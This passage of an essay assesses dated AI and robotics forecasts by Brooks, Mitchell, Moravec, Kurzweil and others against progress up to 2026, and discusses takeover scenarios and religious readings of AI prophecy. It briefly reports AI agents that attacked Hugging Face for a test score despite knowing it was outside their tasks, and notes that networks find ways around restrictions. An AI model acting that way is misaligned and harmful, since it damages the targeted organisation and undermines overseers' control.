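Brooks directed the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founded the robot company iRobot. He rejected the idea that people are more than machines. In *Flesh and Machines* he describes everyone he meets, including his own children, as a big bag of skin full of molecules that interact by rules. He thought a machine could in principle have emotions and be conscious, and suspected Searle and Lanier were afraid of losing humanity's special status. He disagreed with the forecasters about how long the engineering would take and what the world would look like by then.

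He had argued since the 1980s that intelligence depends on having a body in the world. In 1991 he separated this idea into two parts. A robot is *situated* if it responds to what is happening around it now, and *embodied* if it must deal with its own movements and the forces on its body. A talking robot head that reacts to a visitor's expression is situated but hardly embodied. A robot that helps an old man out of bed must be both, because it has to sense his weight shift and support him before he falls.

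Brooks believes most companies now building humanoid robots neglect the second part. They train robots much like characters in a video game, so the result is "just apps with legs and arms". He thinks they are collecting the wrong data about how hands work, and predicts that the robots people can buy will still have pathetic dexterity compared with human hands after 2036.

Moravec had made the same point about seeing and moving, but thought that a few decades of faster computers and commercial robots would solve the problem. Brooks expected it to take longer, but not always by much. Beliefnet's *Robots R Us* (2002) reports that he thought robots that dusted, did the laundry and straightened the towels would be practical within 20 years or less. iRobot has sold tens of millions of floor-cleaning robots, but in 2022 people still had to fold towels themselves.

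In *People are Morphing into Machines*, Brooks (2000) said that reporters always asked him whether robots would decide to take over the world from people. He thought this would never happen, because by then humans would have built the same technology into themselves and no unmodified people would be left. His argument, which is close to Warwick's plan for survival, has held up poorly, because software has advanced enormously since 2000 while brain implants are still treatments for a small number of patients.

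Brooks put the idea better in a 2017 essay on mistakes in predicting AI. He complained that films add one astonishing machine to a world otherwise the same as today's. In reality, he argued, people would meet annoying machines long before murderous ones, and would change both the machines and the rules in response. His argument has held up fairly well. The incidents of 2026 happened while AI systems were still far from able to take over a country, and OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards. But an early warning is useful only if people act on it, and Warwick and Kulveit had both explained why competition or dependence might stop them from doing so. Brooks's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt a sudden takeover, but it is much weaker against a gradual one.

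### Eight years of scored predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Some give a "by" year, but most give a "no earlier than" date. In July 2026 he updated the list in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) and gave early verdicts on seven items that were not due until the end of the year or later. The table combines the two reviews he published in 2026.

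| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Correct: large language models, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent with long-term context, in use | 2025 | Too optimistic: current systems lack lasting memory |
| A robot that can get around almost any American home | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, product no earlier than 2030 | No demonstration yet |
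| A robot that carries a parcel from the van into the house, in use | No earlier than 2028 | Correct: no plausible demonstration yet |
| A robot that gives old people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | Correct: no reliable demonstration of even one |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Still open: progress very slow |
| A robot that seems as intelligent and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Still open |

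In January Brooks concluded that his predictions had held up well but were a little too optimistic overall. Many readers had thought he was a pessimist in 2018.

Brooks's record is impressive but easy to overrate. His prediction that a care robot would come "no earlier than 2028" will be correct if nobody has built one by then, even if nobody has built one by 2100. Brooks admits that he was "way too optimistic" about how soon governments would pay for the research, yet he can still mark the prediction as a success.

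Brooks also grades his own predictions, and several of the grades depend on definitions. He predicted that no driverless taxi service would let passengers choose where to get in and out in a major American city before 2032. Waymo's passengers already do this in several cities, but Brooks does not count it because remote staff sometimes tell the cars what to do. The power cut showed that this distinction is real, but someone who wanted a taxi without a driver would say that he was wrong by years. His verdict on conversational agents is also debatable, since commercial chatbots can now store facts about a user from one conversation to the next.

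The predictions about homes, stairs and hands do not have this problem, because nobody has come close to achieving the feats they describe. They are good evidence that machines' physical skills have lagged far behind their language skills. That lag counts against an armed robot uprising in the near future, but it has little bearing on a gradual handover of control to software.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

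Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute who had studied under Hofstadter and Holland, restated many of the older objections in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), about a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. The paper opens with a long history of failed forecasts. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had said machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and several companies had promised self-driving cars by 2020. Mitchell attributed this overconfidence to four mistakes.

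The first mistake Mitchell described is to treat every success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. She quoted the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. The warning fits Deep Blue, whose methods led to better chess programs and little else. But she also cited GPT-3, a language model that an admirer had called a "step toward general intelligence". The admirer was at least partly right, because GPT-3's successors now write software, translate, solve hard mathematical problems and explain jokes.

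The second mistake is to assume that what people find easy is easy for machines. Moravec's paradox is that such tasks are often hard for machines, and Brooks's empty columns of robot demonstrations support it. Mitchell listed making sense of a scene, holding a conversation and walking down a crowded pavement as everyday abilities that had proved hardest for machines. Conversation is no longer among the hardest, which suggests that the paradox does not reliably predict the order in which machines will acquire abilities, at least when they can learn an ability from a huge written record.

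Mitchell's third criticism concerned language. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott had complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND", and so misled themselves about what the programs did. He suggested calling such a part "G0034" and then trying to convince somebody that it understood anything. Durant had objected to Warwick's descriptions of machines on similar grounds. Mitchell extended the complaint to the names of tests. A program may beat people on a test called "reading comprehension" by exploiting statistical quirks in the questions, and the name then makes the result sound more general than it is. This objection will still apply however much programs improve, because even an excellent score is evidence only about what the test measures.

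The fourth mistake is to think that intelligence is all in the brain, so that a computer with enough power and the right software would have it without a body. The evidence on this is mixed. Models without bodies have become very good at language, mathematics and programming, which few supporters of Mitchell's view expected, but there has been no comparable progress in manual work. A body therefore seems unnecessary for much of what people call thinking, although the models learned from text written by people with bodies.

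In a 2023 interview, Hofstadter said he had once thought machines that rivalled human intelligence were too far away to worry about, but now found the speed of progress terrifying.

### Can a brilliant machine have a stupid goal?

Mitchell also applied the fourth fallacy to the idea of takeover. Bostrom had argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal, so a superintelligent machine might use up the whole Earth to make paperclips. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a climate-control system that restored the atmosphere by getting rid of people. Mitchell replied that these machines were supposed to be brilliant at everything but lack common sense. In people, intelligence is bound up with emotions, desires and a sense of self, and she saw no evidence in psychology or neuroscience that intelligence could be separated from them.

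She had a point about misunderstanding. Current models are trained on so much human writing that they usually interpret requests as intended, and a model told to cut carbon dioxide would be unlikely to interpret that as a request to kill everyone. Wiener's literal-minded genie describes AI less accurately now than it did in 1960.

But a machine can understand what people want and still do something else. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had enough common sense to recognise that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and enough skill to break in anyway. This is closer to what Bostrom described than to Mitchell's picture of intelligence as a single package. She could answer that these agents were far from superintelligent, and that a wiser machine would see that attacking a company for a test score was pointless. But plenty of intelligent people have pursued pointless goals, so it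 would be rash to assume that a more skilled machine will also be wiser.

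## Did the machines arrive when the forecasters said they would?

Several of the forecasters' deadlines had passed by late 2026. The table gives their main dated claims and two that nobody can score.

| Forecaster | Made in | Claim | Date given | What would count as success | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | By 2000 | A machine far better than anyone at every intellectual activity | Missed |
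| Vinge | 1993 | People have the means to create superhuman intelligence | By 2023 | No test given | Too vague to score |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence arrives | 2005 to 2030 | A machine, network or human-machine team beyond any human intellect | Not yet due |
| De Garis | 1993 | An artificial brain of a billion neurons | 2001 | A working brain of that size | Missed |
| Warwick's publisher | 1997 | Robots "could be as intelligent as humans" | 2007 | A robot that matches people in general | Missed |
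| Warwick | 1997 | Machines reach intelligence comparable to that of humans | "Not too distant future" | No test given | Too vague to score |
| Warwick | 1998 | Machines rule and keep people as labourers | 2050 | Machines hold the decisive power | Not yet due |
| Moravec | 1998 | A $1,000 computer does 10¹⁴ operations a second | Before 2030 | Such a computer on sale | Roughly met, depending on the units |
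| Moravec | 1999 | Person-sized robots do almost any simple chore | 2010 | One that vacuums, dusts, delivers parcels and takes out rubbish | Missed |
| Moravec | 1999 | A freely moving machine with human intellectual capabilities | 2040 | A robot that matches people mentally | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | A $4,000 computer matches the brain | 2019 | 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second at that price | Missed |
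| Kurzweil | 1999 | $1,000 buys the power of 1,000 brains | 2029 | 2 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second at that price | Not yet due, but far behind |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | Machines routinely pass the Turing test | 2029 | Judges cannot tell them from people in conversation | Not yet due, but short versions passed |

In *Superhumanism*, Platt (1995) also reports Moravec's forecast of fully conscious machines by 2030. Nobody will be able to judge whether it came true unless people first agree on a test for consciousness.

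None of the missed deadlines was for a takeover. Warwick predicted that machines would rule by 2050, and de Garis expected his war in the second half of the century. The record is therefore evidence about the forecasters' timing, but it is too early to judge their claims about a takeover.

### A brain's worth of computing for $1,000

Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5080, a gaming graphics card, launched in January 2025 at a list price of $999. Nvidia rates it at about 56 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers, a little over half of Moravec's 10¹⁴. But the dollar has lost about half its value since 1998, so his $1,000 is worth about $2,000 now. Nvidia rates the RTX 5090, which launched at $1,999, at about 105 trillion. Buyers also need the rest of a computer, and shops have often charged well above the list price. Even so, Moravec's forecast came very close to being met several years before its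 deadline.

The two figures measure slightly different things. Moravec counted instructions, which are very basic steps on an ordinary processor. In *Rise of the Robots*, he gives the examples of adding two ten-digit numbers and storing the result in memory. Nvidia counts only arithmetic operations, and it counts two when the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step.

Nvidia's figure is also a maximum, which the chip approaches only when thousands of small processors do the same calculation on different numbers. The RTX 5080 can fetch about 240 billion 32-bit numbers a second from its main memory. If every operation needed a fresh number, the card would run at less than 0.5 per cent of its rated speed. Neural networks suit these chips because they can use each fetched number many times.

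They also work well with much less precise numbers. Nvidia advertises 1,801 trillion operations a second for the same card when it uses 4-bit numbers and a shortcut that skips some of the zeros. The RTX 5080 is therefore either half as fast as Moravec's target or 18 times as fast, depending on what counts as an operation.

The card has 16,000 megabytes of memory, far short of the roughly 100 million that Moravec estimated for the brain in his 1998 paper.

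He also forecast the trend well. The Apple laptop he mentioned in 1999 cost $1,600 and ran at about 500 MIPS, or roughly 310 MIPS per $1,000. If we ignore the difference in units, the RTX 5080 delivers about 180,000 times as much computing power per dollar. That is between 17 and 18 doublings in about 25 years, or one every 17 or 18 months, which is close to the middle of the three rates in his chart.

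Dan Kagan-Kans profiled Moravec for New York magazine in July 2026. According to Infobae, he called Moravec's method rudimentary, doubted the estimate of the brain's computing power and noted that computing power had grown unevenly since 1988, but conceded that the prediction ended up on target. Because the trend is exponential, a tenfold error in the estimate for the brain moves the date by only about five years. The prediction's success confirms the price of computing, but not that 10¹⁴ operations a second is the right figure for a brain.

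Kurzweil estimated that the brain does 20 million billion calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure, and expected a computer that fast to cost $4,000 in 2019, or about $6,000 after inflation. *Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares this with a version of Apple's iMac Pro that cost more than $10,000 and could do 11 trillion operations a second, and concludes that he was wrong by a factor of about 1,000. The iMac is a poor choice because its price includes a very good screen. Five of Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti gaming cards would have cost about $6,000 and done about 67 trillion operations a second, which is still 300 times too slow.

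Ray Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing power of 1,000 human brains by 2029. The RTX 5090, a graphics card that costs about that much after adjusting for inflation, is about 200,000 times too slow to match his prediction. Even if speeds doubled every year, closing the gap would take until the 2040s.

### What the $1,000 left out

Moravec's price covered running a finished mind, not training one. Epoch AI has estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. On one machine with the power Moravec forecast, this would take

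5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 5 × 10¹² seconds,

or about 160,000 years. Moravec did expect manufacturers to train robot minds on factory computers 1,000 times as powerful, but one of those would still need 160 years.

His plan assumed a program that learned about as efficiently as a child. A brain that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second performs about 6 × 10²² in twenty years. By his figures, xAI used as much computing to train one model as 8,000 children's brains use in those twenty years. The comparison understates what the model learned in one way, since no child reads a large part of the internet, but it shows how much the forecast depended on efficient learning.

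Finishing the job in three months would take more than 600,000 of Moravec's $1,000 machines running at full speed. This looks much more like his Apollo-scale plan of 1974 than the household computer in his later forecasts. No government funded that plan, but private companies paid for computing on this scale in the 2020s. Their spending is a large part of why language models became so capable before a brain's worth of computing was cheap.

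### Robots in warehouses and homes

In 1999 Moravec counted about 10,000 commercial mobile robots worldwide, most of which followed wires under factory floors. Amazon alone announced its millionth warehouse robot in 2025. Moravec had expected this kind of growth, but from robots that understood their surroundings in three dimensions. Amazon made its robots smarter, but it also simplified their surroundings by having many of them drive over coded markers in areas closed to people.

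Moravec predicted robot vacuum cleaners very accurately. He imagined a machine low enough to fit under furniture that would learn its way around a home, clean when necessary, and return to a dock to recharge and empty its dust. Shops have sold such machines for years. According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of the New York profile, Moravec has owned several robot vacuums, and his current Roborock is the first to meet the hopes he had in the 1980s.

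Hans Moravec predicted that by 2010 a first generation of universal robots would vacuum, dust, deliver parcels and take out the rubbish. In October 2025 the robot company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for the home. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried it before the launch. A person with a virtual-reality headset controlled the robot throughout her test, and it still took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

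Robots without a human operator also do poorly in simulated homes. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, organised by Stanford University researchers, teams wrote programs for 50 household chores. The winner scored 26 per cent, including partial credit for unfinished chores. In real homes, robots also have to cope with worn joints and slippery plates. In his 2026 reviews, Brooks found no plausible demonstration of a robot even carrying a parcel from a van into a house, which suggests that the first generation is at least sixteen years late.

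Moravec predicted a second generation of robots by 2020 that would learn from experience, and a third by 2030 that would learn from simulation. Engineers now use both methods, especially to teach robots to walk, but usually before the robot leaves the laboratory. The methods therefore arrived more or less on time, but the useful household robots he thought they would improve have not.

Lack of computing power does not explain the delay. Moravec thought the first generation would need 5 × 10⁹ operations a second, and the RTX 5080 is more than 10,000 times as fast. That card uses too much electricity for a small robot, but a far weaker chip would meet his requirement. He said he would be wrong if robots still lacked some skills once they had the computing power of a whole human brain. Housework is starting to look like one of those skills, although robots also lack good hands and a good sense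 of touch, which no processor can provide.

### Tests of human-level ability

Whether machines have matched people mentally depends heavily on the definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even for a single definition, how the question was asked could shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. The report is also a small piece of evidence about office work, because language models wrote most of the first draft while people directed, checked and revised it.

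In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute gave its expert panel a demanding definition, under which a system would have to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is easier than Moravec's standard in one respect, because the system needs no body. But a system that outperformed 90% of lawyers, accountants and programmers would still not qualify if it were only mediocre at social work.

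Three tests show how fast AI has improved and why none of them can settle the matter.

| Test | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon, at 50 per cent success | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, released March 2023) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, tested March 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5 per cent (March 2026) | 62.7 per cent (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5 per cent (July 2025) | 97.6 per cent (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

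METR estimates how long tasks would take a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50 per cent time horizon. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. Most employers would also require a success rate far above 50 per cent. When METR first tested GPT-5 in August 2025, it found a horizon of more than two hours at 50 per cent but less than half an hour at 80 per cent. METR's tasks are mostly in software, where it is often clear whether the work succeeded.

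ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into simple games without instructions, so it has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, each using a different harness, the software that feeds the model information and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing a long record of play. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison between models. But customers can use the better harness, so the higher figure may be a better guide to what the system can do in practice. The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra has general intelligence.

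FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of extremely hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which runs the test, found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and replaced the original 50 in this tier with a corrected set of 43. The two scores in the table are not exactly comparable as a result, though errors on that scale could hardly explain a strong model scoring only 5 per cent. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has had access to many of the problems. According to the Chinese technology site QbitAI, Astra later solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the best models. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and this one took about fourteen months.

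None of these tests measures a whole job. In each one, somebody has already chosen the problem, supplied the materials and decided what counts as success, which is often the hardest part of professional work. The panel's forecasts reflect this gap. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute reports that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If it did arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of predicting events, in 2047. But the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, so these dates may well be too late.

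Vinge's outer limit of 2030 is much closer. *Is This the Singularity?* notes that his original thirty years have already passed, and cites OpenAI's announcement that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If the proof holds, the model has done something no mathematician had managed, which would make it superhuman in one field. Vinge expected a superhuman intelligence to transform nearly everything quickly. But his definition also included people working closely with computers, so an admirer could argue that his prediction has already come true.

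jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects an intelligence explosion to start in 2027. That would meet Vinge's deadline, but it is another forecast and cannot count in his favour yet.

### Kurzweil and his graders

Kurzweil made far more predictions with specific dates than the others did. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* has chapters on life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He expected computers in 2009 to be the size of a tablet or smaller, with fairly conventional screens. By 2019, computers would be largely invisible, embedded in walls, furniture and clothing, and would project most images straight into the eye, and people would live past 100 on average. By 2029, computers would connect directly to the brain, life expectancy would reach 120, and machines would routinely pass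 the Turing test by being mistaken for humans in conversation.

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil graded his own 147 predictions for 2009. *More on technological forecasting accuracy* reports that he marked 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86 per cent, a figure his supporters have often repeated. Luu's *Futurist predictions* quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis citing it.

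Outside graders were much harsher.

| Year forecast | Grader | What they graded | Right | Undecided or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 147 predictions | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| 2009 | Volunteers from LessWrong | A selection of the predictions | About 43% | About 14% | About 43% |
| 2009 | Alex Knapp, Forbes | A selection of the predictions | A minority | – | Most |
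| 2019 | 34 volunteers from LessWrong | 105 statements | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* describes how the organiser of the second grading divided Kurzweil's text into 105 statements and asked for volunteers on LessWrong, a discussion site whose members take a strong interest in AI. Of the 46 people who signed up, 34 sent in grades, giving 3,078 verdicts in total, and 24 of them graded every statement. They called 12 per cent of the predictions true, 12 per cent weakly true, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false. The volunteers were not a random sample, but their number makes the result less dependent on any one person's judgement.

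Kurzweil had an interest in a good score, but the graders also counted differently. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* covers an earlier self-assessment in which he listed 108 predictions, not 147, and called 89 of them entirely correct. If a paragraph makes three claims and two come true, a grader who counts each claim separately gives it two out of three, while one who requires the whole paragraph to be right gives it zero.

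Vague wording causes the same kind of trouble. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, the report on the first LessWrong grading, pointed out that "X is Y" could mean that X is always, usually or sometimes Y. If "computers are embedded in clothing" means only that somebody sells a jacket with a computer in it, the prediction was true in 2019, but almost nobody reading it in 1999 would have understood it that way.

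Other forecasts were clearly wrong. The New Atlantis cited Kurzweil's forecast that advances in computing would keep the economy expanding up to 2009, but that year the world was in its worst recession since the 1930s. Slashdot reports that the volunteers also graded false a prediction that phone calls in 2019 would have three-dimensional images so realistic that a person could not tell whether the caller was in the room.

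Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 probably scored lower than those for 2009 because more can go wrong in twenty years than in ten. Many of the later predictions also depended on convincing virtual reality, so they failed together, and the 105 statements provide far fewer than 105 independent tests. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined Kurzweil's book and four other cases and found that experts' judgement about AI dates was generally poor.

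His 2029 forecast for conversation looks much better. In a 2025 experiment by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then judged which was human. They chose GPT-4.5 73 per cent of the time when it had instructions to play a particular character. Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine will pass a harder version of the test, with two-hour interviews, by 2029. He could easily win, even though his hardware forecast was wrong by a factor of hundreds.

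### Moravec looks back

Moravec left public life a few years after *Robot* to work on industrial vehicles at Seegrid, a company he co-founded. He turned down interviews for years until his wife persuaded him to see Kagan-Kans in April 2026. He is now 77 and has a disease that weakens his muscles. Huxiu reports that he spends much of his day on an iPad, talking to ChatGPT about nuclear power, starships and AI. He told Kagan-Kans that his forecast was roughly on track and would not take much longer to come true.

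Gwern, an admirer of Moravec, writes of his "vindication" in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*. The word is fair for his forecasts of the price of computing and his belief that computing power would matter more than elegant theory, but premature for the human-level robot, which he predicted for 2040.

Moravec admitted that he had made one large mistake in expecting engineers to build advanced AI from hand-designed modules, each with a particular ability and rules about what it could do. The models that succeeded are neural networks, which develop their abilities from data. Geoffrey Hinton was working on such networks in the 1980s on the same corridor as Moravec at Carnegie Mellon, but Moravec did not take them seriously because he thought Hinton was copying the outward form of a brain without understanding how it worked. Kagan-Kans noticed that people had rejected Moravec's own ideas for much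 the same reason.

This mistake affects his view of control. When he wrote his books, he assumed that people would program the robots' motives in full detail. He now doubts that restrictions will work very well, because neural networks already find ways around them. He thinks people will have to make way for the machines. The incidents of 2026 support his doubts about restrictions, but they do not show that trained networks cannot be controlled. Several of the best models in the shutdown tests obeyed more than 99 per cent of the time.

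### Why proofs came before laundry

Moravec also got the order of progress wrong. He planned to add reasoning last, to robots that could already manage a kitchen. In 2026 the best models can solve research problems in mathematics, but even the best household robots struggle with a dishwasher. In what is now called Moravec's paradox, he correctly predicted that housework would be hard for robots. He reasoned that the older an ability is in evolutionary terms, the harder it is to reproduce, but this explanation fits the rest of the record less well. Recognising objects by sight is far older than language, yet computers became good at it in the 2010s, once researchers had millions of labelled photographs to train them on.

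The supply of examples is a better explanation. Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Reading that much aloud would take more than a billion hours. No similar record exists of how hard a hand grips a wet glass or what the fingers feel as the glass starts to slip. If a company had people steer 1,000 robots through housework for eight hours every day, it would need over 400 years to collect as many hours.

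Mathematics and programming are also easy to practise. A computer can check a numerical answer or run a program's tests in seconds, so a model can attempt millions of problems and learn from the results. A robot has to attempt each chore in real time, and a person has to clean up after its failures. Simulation helps with walking, but it is harder to simulate how a towel folds or a rubbish bag tears.

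Finally, people can tolerate far more mistakes from software than from household robots. A mathematician can throw away nine bad proofs and keep the tenth. A model that succeeds half the time on a day's programming can already be useful, because a programmer can check its work before using it. Moravec learned from the robot companies of the 1990s that customers would reject a machine that worked perfectly for a month and then fell down the stairs. They wanted at least six months without serious trouble. A household robot that did 50 jobs a day would do about 9,000 in six months. To have even a 50 per cent chance of avoiding a serious mistake over that period, it could make one in no more than about one in 13,000 jobs.

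If robots mainly lack training examples, they could get better at housework quickly once companies have enough robots in homes to collect those examples. Better hands and touch sensors would take longer, because engineers have to design, manufacture and test them.

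## Did the forecasters' circumstances shape what they predicted?

Critics have suggested several reasons why the robot forecasters might have wanted a particular answer, mainly religious hope, fear of death and the rewards of publicity. Such motives can make a forecast wrong, as can misjudging the technology.

### The pattern of an apocalypse

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College, has made the fullest case for a religious explanation. According to *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008), early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic believers felt alienated from the present world, longed for a perfect new one, and expected to receive purified bodies so that they could live in it.

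*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) matches these features to passages in the robot books. Moravec thought the worst thing about death was the "wanton loss of knowledge and function". He believed people could escape death by copying their minds into machines, and that powerful enough computers could resurrect the dead by simulating them. Kurzweil called his work a "spiritual quest" and saw a need for a new religion. De Garis wrote of machines as gods.

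Geraci and Robinson (2019) point out in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* that the order of events is similar too. In Christian tradition, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God destroys the old world. Moravec expected robots to support people in comfort for a while before minds in computers replaced biological life.

Warwick does not fit the pattern well. Geraci counts him among the supporting authors, but notes that he wanted to add computers to the brain rather than leave the body behind. Warwick's world of 2050 has labour camps and incinerators, and no paradise.

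Geraci also compares the West with Japan, where followers of Shinto see spiritual power in manufactured objects as well as natural ones. Shinto priests sometimes led rituals to welcome the first industrial robots at Japanese factories. The comparison suggests that culture affects the stories people tell about robots, though the two societies differ in many ways besides religion.

In *Engineering Prophecies* (2018), Geraci went further, writing that the religious parallels "call into question the likelihood" of godlike machines and immortal robot bodies. He noted that no apocalyptic vision had yet come true. But if a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be here to record it, so such predictions are bound to have a record of complete failure.

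The larger problem is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Johannes Kepler searched for order in the planets' orbits partly because he believed God had used geometry to create the world. This belief led him to a false theory, in which the orbits fitted around five regular solids, and helped lead him to correct laws of planetary motion. Astronomers distinguished the false theory from the correct laws by measuring the planets' motions.

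A forecaster's motives affect how far readers should trust his word. If Moravec would have predicted escape from death whatever the evidence, his confidence is no reason to believe the prediction. But anyone can check his chart of computing prices, which turned out to be roughly right. He had no comparable chart for copying minds, so that forecast depends much more on his judgement.

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala, two researchers on the future of AI, suggest asking whether a non-expert's prediction would be more or less convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, the investor Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. Bill Joy had accidentally judged the Unabomber's argument in this way.

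Believers can explain away their critics just as easily. *TransVision Thursday Keynote Ray Kurzweil* (Cannon, 2007), a set of notes on a talk Kurzweil gave to fellow enthusiasts in Chicago, includes the suggestion that people resist the idea of accelerating change because it threatens their ways of coping with death.

### Two essays from 2026

In *The AI Apocalypse*, the writer Ruby Thelot (2026) applies the religious explanation to present-day warnings. Thelot describes a story in six stages: a corrupted world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, researchers are the rescuers, who give the machine the right values. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

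This conclusion does not follow. Thelot's example of a secular apocalypse is an asteroid that scientists divert at the last second. An asteroid warning could fit all six stages, but astronomers would still have to calculate the orbit. A government that ignored them because the story sounded biblical would be making a serious mistake. Thelot is more persuasive in asking who would benefit from the promised utopia, since only people who could afford to upload their minds or leave the planet would be saved.

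Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) disputes the religious explanation because Christian societies industrialised for more than a century without any widespread fear that technology would destroy civilisation. A few intellectuals worried that coal would run out (and Butler had written his letter about machines), but the public took little notice. The fear spread right after the First World War, once people had seen what machine guns and mass supply by truck could do.

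Some people who feared the next war correctly predicted the bombing of cities but overestimated how much it would achieve. An exaggerated fear can therefore still contain a good technical forecast. Palladium also accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately from the general pattern.

### Just in time to be saved

A more specific claim is that forecasters place the event they predict just within their own lifetimes. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, noticed this among colleagues who hoped to copy their minds into computers. For a talk in 1993, she collected public predictions of when such copying would be possible and compared them with the years in which the predictors would turn seventy. According to Brooks, the years matched for every predictor. But Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data.

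In *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), Kevin Kelly of Wired turned Maes's observation into a law, which he named after her and the journalist Joel Garreau. The law holds that most favourable predictions about future technology give a date within the predictor's lifetime. Kelly gathered predictions of the Singularity and found that half did so, assuming each predictor lived to 100. This is weak support, because under that assumption a 40-year-old could name any year in the next sixty and still fit the law.

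The forecasters' own dates look more suggestive.

| Forecaster | Born | Date he gave | Age he would reach that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1916 | 2000 | 84 |
| Vinge | 1944 | 2030 | 86 |
| Kurzweil | 1948 | 2029 | 81 |
| Moravec | 1948 | 2040 | 92 |
| Warwick | 1954 | 2050 | 96 |
| De Garis | 1947 | After 2050 | Over 100 |

Kurzweil, Moravec and Good had high hopes for the machines and predicted dates when they would be in their eighties or early nineties. Warwick and de Garis described disasters and put them later. But Vinge feared the event and still gave an early date, and six famous men are far too few to test for a general rule. Moravec's 1974 forecast would also have come true when he was about 36. He later moved the date because he changed his assumptions, not because he was getting older.

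Armstrong and Sotala ran a much larger test. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with superhuman AI, had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. For 55 of the 95, he and Sotala could estimate when the predictor would die.

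If the law were strictly true, the predicted dates would cluster around the predictors' expected deaths. Only 12 of the 55 predictions, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. About 17 per cent would have done so by chance if the gaps between the two dates had been spread evenly over sixty years. Armstrong and Sotala therefore rejected the claim that people predict AI for the end of their lives. Their test did not rule out Kelly's looser version, in which the event only has to come before the predictor dies.

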